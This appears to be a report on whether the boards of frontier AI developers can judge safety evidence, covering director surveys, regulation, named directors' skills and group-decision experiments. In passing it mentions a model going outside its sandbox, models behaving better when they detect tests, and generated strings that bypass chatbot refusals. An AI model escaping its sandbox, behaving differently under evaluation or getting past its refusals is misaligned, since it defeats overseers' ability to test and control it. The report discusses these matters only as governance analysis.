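Other guides have a similar audience. KPMG and INSEAD's *AI Governance Principles for Boards* (2026) covers strategy, technology and security, the workforce, trustworthy AI and the work of the board. The World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership* bases its governance advice partly on general principles, such as the board's role in setting a company's ethical tone. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' 2024 guide, also mainly for organisations that use AI, treats skills and culture as one of eight elements of good AI governance. EqualAI (2026), a nonprofit, wants directors to know enough to "ask informed questions and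 evaluate risks". A developer's board needs something close to this, but its directors would have to ask very different questions.

### What the surveys asked

Some of the most widely quoted figures come from Deloitte's *Governance of AI*, The Conference Board's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* (2026), BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) and NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025). The table puts a question in quotation marks if the organisation published its exact wording.

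| Source | Sample and date | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 695 people in 56 countries, 84% of them directors and 16% executives, January–February 2025 | How much respondents thought their boards knew about AI | 66% said "limited to no knowledge or experience" |
| The Conference Board, survey | 130 executives, mostly at US public companies, published April 2026 | How fluent executives thought their boards were in AI | 23% said highly, 51% moderately, 25% low or not at all |
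| The Conference Board, disclosures | S&P 500 companies, data as of December 2025 | AI expertise that companies reported among their directors | 2.7%, up from 1.5% in 2021 |
| BCG | 274 directors of companies with revenue of at least $100 million, March 2026 | "How would you assess the level of AI understanding in your current board position?" | 75% said level with their peers or ahead |
| NACD | 211 respondents from US public companies' boards, 2025 | "Which of the following activities relating to AI oversight has your board performed?" | 62% had set aside time to discuss AI, and 21% had checked where the company used it |

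People often credit the 66% figure to the wrong organisation. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* attributes it to McKinsey, and CLS Blue Sky Blog attributes what appears to be the same finding to EY. McKinsey's article credits Deloitte in a footnote, though that footnote also cites a McKinsey survey. The figure probably comes from a single survey, but a director who saw all three attributions might think three surveys had agreed.

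Deloitte's figure is also old. The share fell from 79% in mid-2024 to 66% in early 2025 and has probably fallen further since, although directors may also find it harder to admit ignorance now that people expect them to know about AI.

### Why the figures differ

BCG's question compares directors with their peers, so even honest answers may not show how much they know. If everyone on a board knew very little about AI, they could all truthfully say they were keeping pace. BCG also surveyed 351 chief executives, and nearly 40% said their boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy. Chief executives may see gaps that directors miss, but they may also be quick to call a board ignorant when it disagrees with them.

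Executives' ratings of boards depend heavily on which executives answer. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026) found that 95% of executives who sat on their company's board rated it good or excellent, compared with 17% of those who rarely dealt with it. That question was about boards' work in general, but ratings of AI knowledge could vary in the same way. According to *From Principles to Practice*, The Conference Board's 130 executives were leaders in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship. They may deal with their boards often but not know enough machine learning to judge what directors understand. The 23% figure comes from these executives, but CLS Blue Sky Blog reports it as the share of directors who call themselves fluent.

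The Conference Board's 2.7% comes from what companies publish about their directors. Its press release describes these figures as shares of directors in one place and of companies in another. With about 11 directors on each board, 2.7% of S&P 500 directors would be roughly 150 people, while 2.7% of the companies would be 13 or 14. According to another report, cited by Axios, 13% of S&P 500 companies, or 65, have at least one director with AI-related expertise. That fits better with 2.7% being a share of directors, though the two reports may define expertise differently.

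When researchers work from biographies, their results depend heavily on how expertise is defined. MSCI, which sells data to investors, used GPT-4 to read more than 24,000 directors' biographies and sort their AI expertise into direct, ancillary and transferable, with a job in machine learning counting as direct. This method can show who has worked in the field but not who has kept up, and it might miss a banker who had spent two years studying model evaluations. Investors are also asking companies to describe directors' technology skills more specifically, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Meeting Investor Expectations on AI* (2026). These fuller descriptions could raise the share of directors with disclosed AI expertise even if directors know no more than before.

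NACD's survey counts activities, which are easier to verify than knowledge but are only indirect evidence of it. A board can discuss AI at every meeting and still misunderstand most of what it hears. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), based on 772 directors and executives, has the same limitation. Counts of companies that disclose how their boards oversee AI share it and also vary with the companies chosen. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) reports that the shareholder adviser ISS found such disclosures at 245 of more than 3,000 US companies (about 8%), while Glass Lewis, another adviser, found them at 54% of the S&P 100.

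These surveys show that directors feel a gap in their knowledge, but none tested what they know. In PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026), 71% named AI as the skill their boards most needed to strengthen. But only 27% thought specialised expertise was very important in a new director, compared with 81% for fitting in with the board's culture. Boards mostly try to close the gap by learning on the job. Morrison's *AI Governance* (2026) reports that, in the Conference Board's survey, 67% build knowledge through discussion at ordinary meetings and 49% through briefings from management or experts. If an AI developer's directors relied on management's briefings, they would be learning to judge safety claims from the people who make those claims.

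### What laws and codes require

The main laws and codes for frontier developers assign responsibilities to companies, and sometimes to their boards, but do not require directors to have expertise in AI.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking the most serious risks from their models. A board committee can do the overseeing, but the code doesn't require its members to have a technical background. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, not boards, as CLS Blue Sky Blog points out. As passed in 2024, the act required companies to ensure that people who operate AI systems for them know enough about AI, but it did not single out directors.

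California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They must also publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance. New York's RAISE Act will also require published safety frameworks when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law sets qualifications for directors, so a board could receive the staff reports without understanding them.

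Delaware law doesn't define what directors must know about AI. In *AI in the Boardroom*, Bafus, Bell and Grasso advise that directors have a duty to set up and monitor systems for governing AI, particularly when it poses a critical risk to the business. This is the same duty as in the Boeing case, and directors can meet it without being experts.

US rules are more specific about directors' knowledge of finance. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed a law in 2002 requiring listed companies to disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, why. The main US stock exchanges also expect every member of that committee to understand financial statements. No equivalent rule requires a listed AI developer's safety committee to include anyone who understands safety evaluations.

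In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, proposed requiring companies to disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise. It dropped the idea the following year, reasoning that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy can often oversee cybersecurity without being specialists. That argument is weaker for frontier AI, because there are no settled standards for non-specialist directors to rely on. Even so, a rule requiring companies to disclose directors' AI expertise might do little good if companies complied with a vague line in a biography.

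### What the general guides leave out

The table compares three of the guides with the five competencies and constructive challenge.

| What a developer's board needs | Sandlin and colleagues | Baig and colleagues | STAR framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Basic warnings, such as that a model can give different answers to the same question | A general understanding of how AI works, plus some experienced directors where AI is central | Whether the company has the data and talent it needs |
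| Evaluation and interpretability | Whether the company can check suppliers' claims about accuracy | Whether systems are stable and explainable | Evidence that controls work |
| Security | Data security and new cyber threats | Cybersecurity, among other risks | Whether defences keep up with AI-powered attacks |
| National security | None of the four parts is devoted to it | Missing | Missing |
| Catastrophic-risk judgment | AI as part of ordinary risk management | Thresholds above which a person must approve | Limits on risk and forbidden uses, but no method for irreversible harm |
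| Constructive challenge | Independent judgment, and control over what management reports | Directors who can credibly challenge management | Insisting on evidence |

The guides are most useful on how to challenge management, which varies least between industries. They are also of some use on security, and a supplement by Clinton, Kenyon and colleagues on AI and cybersecurity goes further, with a chapter on boards' readiness. But protecting a company from other people's AI is different from protecting model weights or keeping the company's own agents contained during a test.

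The guides' largest gaps are in national security and catastrophic risk. Their coverage of evaluation is also thinner than it looks, because a company that buys AI mainly needs to know whether a product works as advertised. A developer also needs to know what someone determined to misuse the model could do with it, and whether the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. These omissions are reasonable in guides for companies such as banks, whose directors never have to decide whether to release a frontier model. But evidence in favour of the guides may not apply to frontier developers. For example, the MIT study that McKinsey cites for the value of AI-savvy boards measured financial returns, not safety.

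### Could a director trained this way question a release?

Suppose a director who has mastered all of the general guides joins the board of a frontier developer. Management wants to release a model and reports, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.2, that it went outside its sandbox far less often than an older model.

The director would probably ask who chose this measure, whether anyone independent had checked it, how quickly the board would hear about an incident and which executive was accountable. These are good questions, and some boards haven't asked them. But executives could answer all of them well even if the comparison were nearly meaningless. The guides wouldn't prompt the director to ask how many scenarios were used, or whether the model had identified them as likely tests. If an executive volunteered that the model often had, but that this made little difference, the director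 couldn't tell whether the evidence supported that second claim.

A director who met a general standard of AI knowledge could question a release decision, but could not reliably judge the answers. A developer could measure this remaining gap more directly than the surveys do. Staff from outside the team that ran the tests could take an old evaluation report, remove the sample size, add a conclusion that the results don't support, and give each director an hour to say what is wrong with it. The exercise would embarrass some directors, so the chair should probably go first.

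## What skills do the boards of the leading AI developers have?

No developer has published the results of a test like that, so outsiders have to judge directors by their careers. At OpenAI, the two outside directors who have worked in machine learning have no vote on the company's board. At Anthropic, the only director with that background is the chief executive. At Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the people who know the most about AI safety generally work below board level.

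### The coding rule

In the tables below, a director has a competence only if they have worked professionally in it:

- machine learning: building models or doing research on them, but not running a business that uses or sells them
- evaluation and interpretability: testing models, or researching how to test or explain them
- security: defending or attacking computer systems, or running an organisation that does
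- national security: a job in defence, intelligence or foreign policy
- catastrophic risk: studying or managing harms that are rare, enormous and irreversible

Serving on an AI company's board doesn't count, because otherwise every member of a safety committee would qualify on the day they joined. We say that people with borderline careers "arguably" qualify.

Under this strict rule, Sam Altman does not count as having machine learning skills, because he was never a researcher, even though he has run OpenAI for years. Neither does Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards and runs Sierra, a startup that sells AI agents.

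### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the eight directors the OpenAI Foundation had in June 2026. Two bank chiefs joined in July, and Paul Christiano joined on September 9. The foundation had announced no further changes by October 1, the date of this table.

| Foundation director | Career | Role on the company's board | Competencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; runs Sierra | Chair | None |
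| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Director (executive) | None |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora; former chief technology officer of Facebook | Director | None |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Cancer doctor; former head of the Gates Foundation | Director | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command | Director | Security, national security |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor at BlackRock | Director | None |
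| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | Director | Arguably security |
| David Vélez | Founder and head of Nubank, a Latin American digital bank | Director | None |
| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY; former chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs | Director | Arguably catastrophic risk |
| Zico Kolter | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon | Observer, no vote | Machine learning, evaluation |
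| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher; US government adviser | Observer, no vote | Machine learning, evaluation, catastrophic risk; arguably national security |

Reports differ on Christiano's role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was on the boards of both the company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's announcement says he is a director of the Foundation and "a non-voting observer" at the company. The Foundation's account is more reliable because it appoints the company's directors.

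Christiano and Kolter are two of the eleven voting members of the Foundation's board. They also vote on its Safety and Security Committee, so they can help halt a release. But they have no vote on the company's board, which makes the decisions that lead up to a release, such as how to divide a budget between safety and new models.

Christiano's appointment also met Delaware's deadline for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, with seven weeks to spare. OpenAI had said that an existing director would move into this role, but it recruited a newcomer instead, so no existing director lost a vote.

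Kolter specialises in AI safety and robustness, meaning how well a model resists attempts to trick it. In 2023 he and several colleagues showed that software could generate strings of near-gibberish that got past the refusals of leading chatbots, so he is well placed to question claims that safeguards work. He also co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests models' defences, so the other directors should know which developers pay it. He describes the committee's job in Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) as "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only threats to human existence.

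Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and a grading model learns to reward the kind they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where the outside evaluator METR began as a project. Since 2024 he has worked on testing frontier models for the US government, including for abilities that matter to national security.

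This experience also has drawbacks, because Christiano will have to judge training methods developed from his own and evidence from an evaluator he helped to start. He is also keeping his government post, though he will stay out of all model evaluations there and anything to do with OpenAI. But he seems unlikely to be lenient with management. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site retelling a TechCrunch report, quotes him as writing that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

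The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", but in July it gave different reasons for appointing Vélez and Vince. It praised their experience of leading global institutions and using technology to widen access to financial services, which Taylor said would help as OpenAI served more businesses and people. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. When Ogunlesi joined in January 2025, OpenAI likewise cited his knowledge of corporate finance and infrastructure investment.

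News of the two bankers came in the same week as OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, since companies usually spend months looking for directors. Christiano's appointment seven weeks later could more plausibly have been a response to the break-in, though the announcement doesn't mention it.

### Anthropic

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose directors but don't sit on the board. The table lists the directors as of November 10, 2026, and the trustees as of October 21.

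| Person | Career | Position | Competencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive; former head of research at OpenAI | Director (executive) | Machine learning, evaluation, catastrophic risk |
| Daniela Amodei | President; former head of safety and policy at OpenAI | Chair of the board (executive) | Arguably catastrophic risk |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at Spark Capital, which has invested in Anthropic | Director (investor) | None |
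| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Director, elected by the trust | None |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; former White House official | Director, elected by the trust | None |
| Vas Narasimhan | Doctor; head of the drug company Novartis | Director, elected by the trust | None |
| Vacant | | Director, elected by the trust | |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Chair of the trust | None |
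| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Trustee | National security |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Trustee | Arguably catastrophic risk |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist; advises the US government on defence and technology | Trustee | Arguably national security |
| Vacant | | Trustee | |

Anthropic probably had the same six directors when its shares began trading on November 19 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), since its *Announcements* reported no new director between the October filing and November 10.

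The listing did change who elects Razavi. Before it, according to loops, holders of preferred shares elected one director, Razavi. Stockholders as a whole now fill that seat, and the founders can outvote everyone else, so an investor's representative needs the founders' support to stay on the board.

Directors chosen by the trust held a majority on Anthropic's board for less than four months. Anthropic said that Narasimhan's appointment, which came after Liddell's in February 2026, had given them the majority. It ended when Jay Kreps, a software executive and another of the trust's directors, resigned in May.

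None of Anthropic's four outside directors has any of the five competencies under the coding rule, though the rule slightly understates the relevant experience of some of them. Hastings trained as a computer scientist and founded a company that made debugging tools before he started Netflix. Narasimhan ran drug development at Novartis, so he would probably quickly see what was wrong with a trial in which almost everybody failed. Desmond-Hellmann, an OpenAI director who led the development of cancer drugs at Genentech, could do the same. But this experience covers only part of what a director needs to know about testing models, because a model, unlike a drug, may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

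The trust has a similar gap. Anthropic's prospectus says the trustees are meant to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three areas, but no trustee has worked professionally in AI safety.

Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist on Anthropic's trust, comes closest. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that he uses AI in his research every day and has written about keeping AI-assisted research reproducible. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he also advised Harvard's arts and sciences faculty on generative AI and helped it get access to Claude. This makes him an experienced user of these models, which is different from having trained or tested them.

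The trust used to have an AI safety expert, Christiano, who was one of its first five trustees. He left in 2024 to work for the government and now oversees safety at Anthropic's main rival. The trust has one vacancy among its own members and one board seat to fill, so it could appoint specialists without removing anybody.

Anthropic's stated reasons suggest that it mostly wants people who have used good judgment in other difficult fields:

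- Liddell had a record of helping organisations "when the stakes are highest", Anthropic quoted Daniela Amodei as saying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) added that he had played a key role in taking General Motors public.
- Narasimhan had spent his career "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly".
- Bernanke would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies, according to Anthropic (2026).
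- Stubbs had followed the evidence even when it went against the accepted view. He was part of a team that found the universe's expansion to be speeding up.

Liddell had also been deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Trump still ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products two weeks after Liddell's appointment, despite any hope the company may have had that this experience would help its relations with the government.

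Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the only member of its board with a professional background in machine learning. If he tells the board that a training method is safe, no other director has the experience to contradict him. Anthropic already employs hundreds of people who understand AI, so its board may gain more from someone who has run a drug company or a central bank than from another AI expert, but those employees report to Amodei.

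### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Shareholders of the larger technology companies elect directors every year. The next table shows the boards they elected in 2025, and some members will have changed since.

| Company | Executives, founders and investors | Other directors | Competencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Sundar Pichai, chief executive; Larry Page and Sergey Brin, founders; John Doerr and Ram Shriram, investors | John Hennessy (chair), Frances Arnold, R. Martin Chávez, Roger Ferguson, Robin Washington | Brin: machine learning. Arnold and Chávez: arguably machine learning |
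| Meta, May 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive and chair; Marc Andreessen and Charlie Songhurst, investors | Peggy Alford, John Arnold, Patrick Collison, John Elkann, Drew Houston, Nancy Killefer, Robert Kimmitt, Dina Powell McCormick, Hock Tan, Tracey Travis, Dana White, Tony Xu | Kimmitt and Powell McCormick: national security |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Satya Nadella, chief executive and chair; Reid Hoffman, investor | Hugh Johnston, Teri List, Catherine MacGregor, Mark Mason, Sandra Peterson, Penny Pritzker, John David Rainey, Charles Scharf, John Stanton, Emma Walmsley | Pritzker: arguably national security |

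Alphabet's board had the most scientific knowledge of the three. Hennessy is a distinguished computer scientist, though his field is processor design. Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, has used machine learning to engineer proteins. Chávez wrote a doctoral thesis around 1990 on expert systems that reason with probabilities, then went into banking. Brin had returned to work on Google's AI models, but he is also a founder with a large stake in their success. None of the four had made a career of AI safety.

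The heads of the three companies' AI laboratories were not directors either. They can brief the board, but they report to the chief executive, so outside directors have the same problem as at Anthropic. Unlike at Anthropic, the experts attend board meetings only if someone invites them.

These companies choose directors to oversee much more than AI, including advertising, cloud computing and office software. Alphabet and Microsoft explain their choices in annual statements to shareholders, citing broad qualities such as leadership and financial expertise. When Meta added Elkann, Songhurst and White in January 2025, Zuckerberg said they would help the company with opportunities in AI and wearable devices, but did not suggest that they would check whether its models were safe. Elkann runs an investment company, Songhurst invests in technology, and White runs a mixed martial arts league.

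xAI, which makes the Grok models, has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. SpaceX was a private company until that summer and had published little about its board. Before it bought xAI, its directors included Musk, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, and the investors Antonio Gracias and Luke Nosek. None of these four had worked as a machine-learning researcher. Shotwell had spent decades in an industry where small engineering faults destroy rockets, which would be useful experience for judging what a safety test leaves out.

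### Skills on paper and oversight in practice

Someone else applying the coding rule could reach different totals. Seligman, for instance, dealt with the aftermath of the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which the US government blamed on North Korea. She managed the crisis as a lawyer and didn't secure computers, but she has seen what a hostile state can do to a company. Vince and Bernanke managed financial risks, which can be rare and enormous but are usually reversible.

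| Outside members with at least one competence | Counting only clear cases | Counting arguable cases too |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| OpenAI's company board | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Anthropic's board | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Anthropic's trust | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Anthropic's board scores lowest either way. But the rule is based only on directors' past jobs, so it doesn't reflect what they have learned since or whether they have kept up with their field. Hastings would still score nothing if he had spent two years studying evaluations, and Nakasone would keep his credit for security even if he never read another technical report.

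How much time directors have also matters. At least five of the Foundation's ten outside directors (Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince) run companies, and Kolter runs a university department. A generalist who spends a weekend on a long safety report may find more problems in it than a specialist who has only an hour to read it.

Directors' skills are also a poor guide to their influence, a large share of which belongs to the chair. OpenAI's chair is an outside director, but Anthropic's is Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Even if she is good at drawing out criticism, some of it will be of her own work. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements for independent directors.

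Directors and trustees may also hope to work for the company one day. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined Anthropic's trust for his expertise in law and international affairs, which the trust's chair said it needed as governments adopted AI. He left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. At Meta, Powell McCormick left the board in December 2025 and became the company's president a month later. Neither move shows that the person had been lenient with management, but a board could reduce the temptation by agreeing on a waiting period before members can take a job at the company.

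Outsiders know least about what information these people receive. When TechCrunch asked OpenAI in September what Kolter thought of its approach to safety after the summer's incidents, the company did not reply. Kolter had said nothing publicly about the incidents, though he may have been pressing management hard in private. loops found that Anthropic's charter before the listing required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The trust agreement was still secret then, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees were also entitled to see a worrying test result.

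## Is one technical director enough, or must the whole board be literate?

Anthropic's trust could fill the board's empty seat with a machine-learning researcher, but one technical director may not be enough. An expert can tell the other directors when management's answer is poor, but can also become the only one who thinks hard about the subject.

### The case for a single expert

Few people understand how developers train and test frontier models, and even fewer also have the time and temperament to serve on a board. A company that required deep technical knowledge of every director might never fill its seats. It may not need every director to be an expert, because much of an expert's role on a board is to warn the others about problems. Suppose the head of research says that a model failed a dangerous task, and the technical director points out that the testers stopped it after two minutes.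 The other directors can see that the model might have succeeded with more time, even if they don't know how to run the test.

The law professors Nili and Shapira argue in *Specialist Directors* that a company is most likely to use a specialist director's knowledge where the subject is "mission critical", as flight safety is at Boeing. They are more doubtful when investors or regulators press every company to appoint the same kind of specialist. A frontier developer is much like Boeing in this respect, because its main product is also what could cause the harm.

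The expert would have to be an outside director, unlike Ilya Sutskever on OpenAI's 2023 board.

### The case against

Gesser, Juergens and Regner, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, warn in *Board Oversight of AI* (April 2026) that if a board appoints an AI expert, the other directors may defer too much to that person, so that the board debates less and becomes worse at judging management for itself. They also say that the other directors have less reason to learn about AI over time, that candidates are scarce, and that many candidates own shares in AI companies or do business with them.

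Nili and Shapira call the first problem authority bias. They add that companies competing for a few specialists may end up with people who have little time or don't understand the business. The American Association for Physician Leadership notes that directors with expertise in a narrow field, such as AI, sometimes go quiet on other subjects unless someone invites them to speak.

Gesser and colleagues also think that the share of companies that need an AI expert on the board is "very small", because AI is rarely that fundamental to a business. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly belong to that small share, so this is no argument against an expert on their boards. The lawyers' alternative is to rely on management and outside advisers. That suits a bank better than an AI developer, whose board has to check management's own claims about AI.

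The warnings about deference and conflicts of interest apply to developers too, probably with more force. Most people who know how to train a frontier model have worked for a developer, and a director who has to sit out a vote because of a conflict can't help the board decide it. But Gesser and colleagues don't conclude that boards should turn good candidates away. They want every director to have basic AI literacy, whether or not the board has an expert.

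People may defer to experts less readily than the lawyers fear. *Equality bias impairs collective decision making across cultures* reports experiments in Denmark, Iran and China in which pairs of people made visual judgments together. They gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight, even after the researchers told them who was better at the task. A board that behaved this way would give its expert's view of a safety test little more weight than any other director's. Board decisions are very different from visual judgments, and a board's expert may be famous, so deferring too much and deferring too little both seem possible.

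### MIT's three-director cut-off

The best-known evidence that one expert is too few comes from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research. Its first study, in 2019, used software to search directors' biographies for words that suggested knowledge of digital business. Relihan's *The one thing missing from your board of directors* reports that 295 of 1,233 large companies had at least three "digitally savvy" directors. Those companies had 38% faster revenue growth and a 34% higher return on assets than their peers.

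Woerner reports in *Digitally Savvy Boards* that companies with one or two digitally savvy directors did no better financially. One board chair told the researchers that a single savvy director hadn't changed much and that two "talked mostly to each other", but that with three, digital business came up in every discussion.

The centre repeated the work in 2024 and published the results in March 2025. It searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 US-listed companies with revenue above $1 billion, using a new list of 162 terms developed from 31 basic ones, such as AI and technology ethics. The researchers kept the cut-off of three directors, and 26% of boards met it. Those companies' average return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) was 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the other companies' was 3.8 points below.

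The second figure adds little to the first, because if a quarter of companies are well above average, the rest must be somewhat below it. The two gaps, weighted by each group's share of companies, nearly cancel out (0.26 × 10.9 and 0.74 × 3.8 are both about 2.8).

*AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, the follow-up article by Weill, Woerner and Banner, makes a causal claim in its title that these figures can't support. Successful companies may find it easier to recruit sought-after directors. The companies with savvy boards were also much larger, worth on average $15.5 billion more than was normal in their industries. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to follow companies before and after they gained a third savvy director and compare them with similar companies that didn't.

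Keywords are also a weak measure of knowledge. A biography may mention AI because the director once ran a company that sold it. Nili and Shapira found companies that described the same director's expertise differently, and companies that claimed more skills when nothing had changed.

MIT's results give another reason for doubt. When the researchers reused their 2019 keywords in 2024, 72% of boards passed and the financial advantage had disappeared. Woerner thinks this happened because digital knowledge had become normal. Perhaps it had, but directors' biographies may also have filled up with fashionable words. The advantage came back with the new keyword list. That would happen if AI knowledge helps, but also if AI terms mostly pick out companies that were already doing well.

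A keyword search of directors' biographies would be even less useful at an AI developer, where almost any biography can mention AI. Profit also doesn't measure safety. Boeing made a record profit in 2018, the year of the first 737 MAX crash. A board that knew a lot about AI could raise profits by approving models faster.

In the LSE Business Review, John Almandoz and András Tilcsik describe a study of bank failure, an outcome closer to safety. They followed 1,307 US banks from 1996 to 2012. Overall, the share of bankers on a bank's board made no clear difference to whether it failed. But among banks that were growing fast, lending in unusual markets or facing intense competition, those with more bankers on the board were more likely to fail.

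Almandoz and Tilcsik suggest that the bankers were set in their ways and too confident, and that other directors deferred to them. One banker on a board told the researchers that "almost every deal is doable". This finding is also a correlation, but AI developers grow fast and compete intensely, so their boards should take it seriously. The risk probably comes more from filling a board with people who have built AI products than from appointing people who have spent their careers looking for faults in them.

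### When only one person knows

Psychologists use a standard experiment, called a hidden profile, to study the problem a board faces when each director knows something different. They divide the facts about a decision so that each person's share points to a poor option and only the combined facts reveal the best one. In the first such experiment, in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were divided.

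Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, used a hidden-profile task to test how disagreement affects group decisions. Groups of three students chose one of four pilots for an airline. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six points per pilot, chosen so that the best pilot looked worse than the rest. The researchers asked each student for a preference before forming the groups.

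| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong pilot | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| All three had every fact from the start | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right, apparently because people talked longer and brought up more of the facts. Groups that disagreed spent about 26 minutes on the decision, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. A director who objects to a release for a bad reason may therefore still help the board find a good one. But when one member was right from the start, 38% of groups still chose the wrong pilot.

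Experienced directors do no better than students. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch nonprofits, in groups of three. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, only eight (19%) chose the best candidate. In 28 groups, two members initially preferred the same candidate and the third disagreed. The dissenter's candidate won in four of those groups. The directors were confident in their decisions whether or not the decisions were right.

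Half the groups in the Dutch experiment used a procedure meant to improve discussion, such as having each member speak for one candidate. Three of the 21 groups with a procedure chose the right candidate, compared with five of the 21 without one. The directors worked from memory, had 15 minutes and didn't know that their information differed, so a real board that can consult its papers should do somewhat better.

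A lone dissenter may also give in to the majority. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated an experiment by Solomon Asch with 210 people, some of whom compared the lengths of lines after hearing actors give the same wrong answer. Those participants went along with the wrong answer 33% of the time, and 25% of the time when the researchers paid them for accuracy. In Asch's experiments in the 1950s, a single ally who gave the right answer cut such errors by about three-quarters. This is perhaps the best argument for a second technical director.

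Expertise helps a group most when the other members know who has it. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (1995), Garold Stasser and colleagues gave groups of three a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. Groups found the murderer more often when everyone was told who had extra clues about which suspect. Telling each member only about their own extra clues made no difference. In *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* (2013), Baumann and Bonner found that groups discussed an expert's unique information much more thoroughly when a majority knew who the expert was.

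However, the expert doesn't make the others more forthcoming. In *The Impact of Experts on Information Sharing During Group Discussion*, Franz and Larson (2002) expected experts to draw more information out of the rest of the group, but found only that the experts contributed more themselves.

The other directors may also need some minimum level of knowledge. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* describes an experiment in which pairs of people had to spot an odd shape. Pairs did better than the better partner would have done alone only if the weaker partner was at least 40% as sensitive to the difference between the shapes. Below that, they did worse. We can't measure a director's knowledge as a percentage of a machine-learning researcher's, so the experiment is only a loose analogy for a board.

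### One release, three boards

In an invented example, a developer with seven outside directors wants to release a model next week. The model solved 52% of the tasks in a test of weapons-related biology, and the company's threshold is 60%. Three facts ought to worry the board:

- The testers limited how much the model could write, and it ran out of room on 12% of the tasks. If it could have solved two-thirds of those, it would have reached the threshold. This is in a technical appendix.
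- The threshold was 50% until March, when management changed the test. This is in the board's old papers.
- The first large customer will get the model without its usual filters. This is in a contract that two directors approved.

If a board has one expert and six generalists, and the expert reads the appendix and objects, the board will probably delay the release, as it was designed to. But the expert may have used the same limit for years and see nothing wrong with it, in which case nobody else will notice. The two directors who know about the contract assume the expert has allowed for it and don't bring it up. The board can fail even if the expert does object. The head of research may reply that a higher limit makes no difference, and then the six generalists, who can't judge the dispute, have to choose between two experts, one of whom they have trusted for years.

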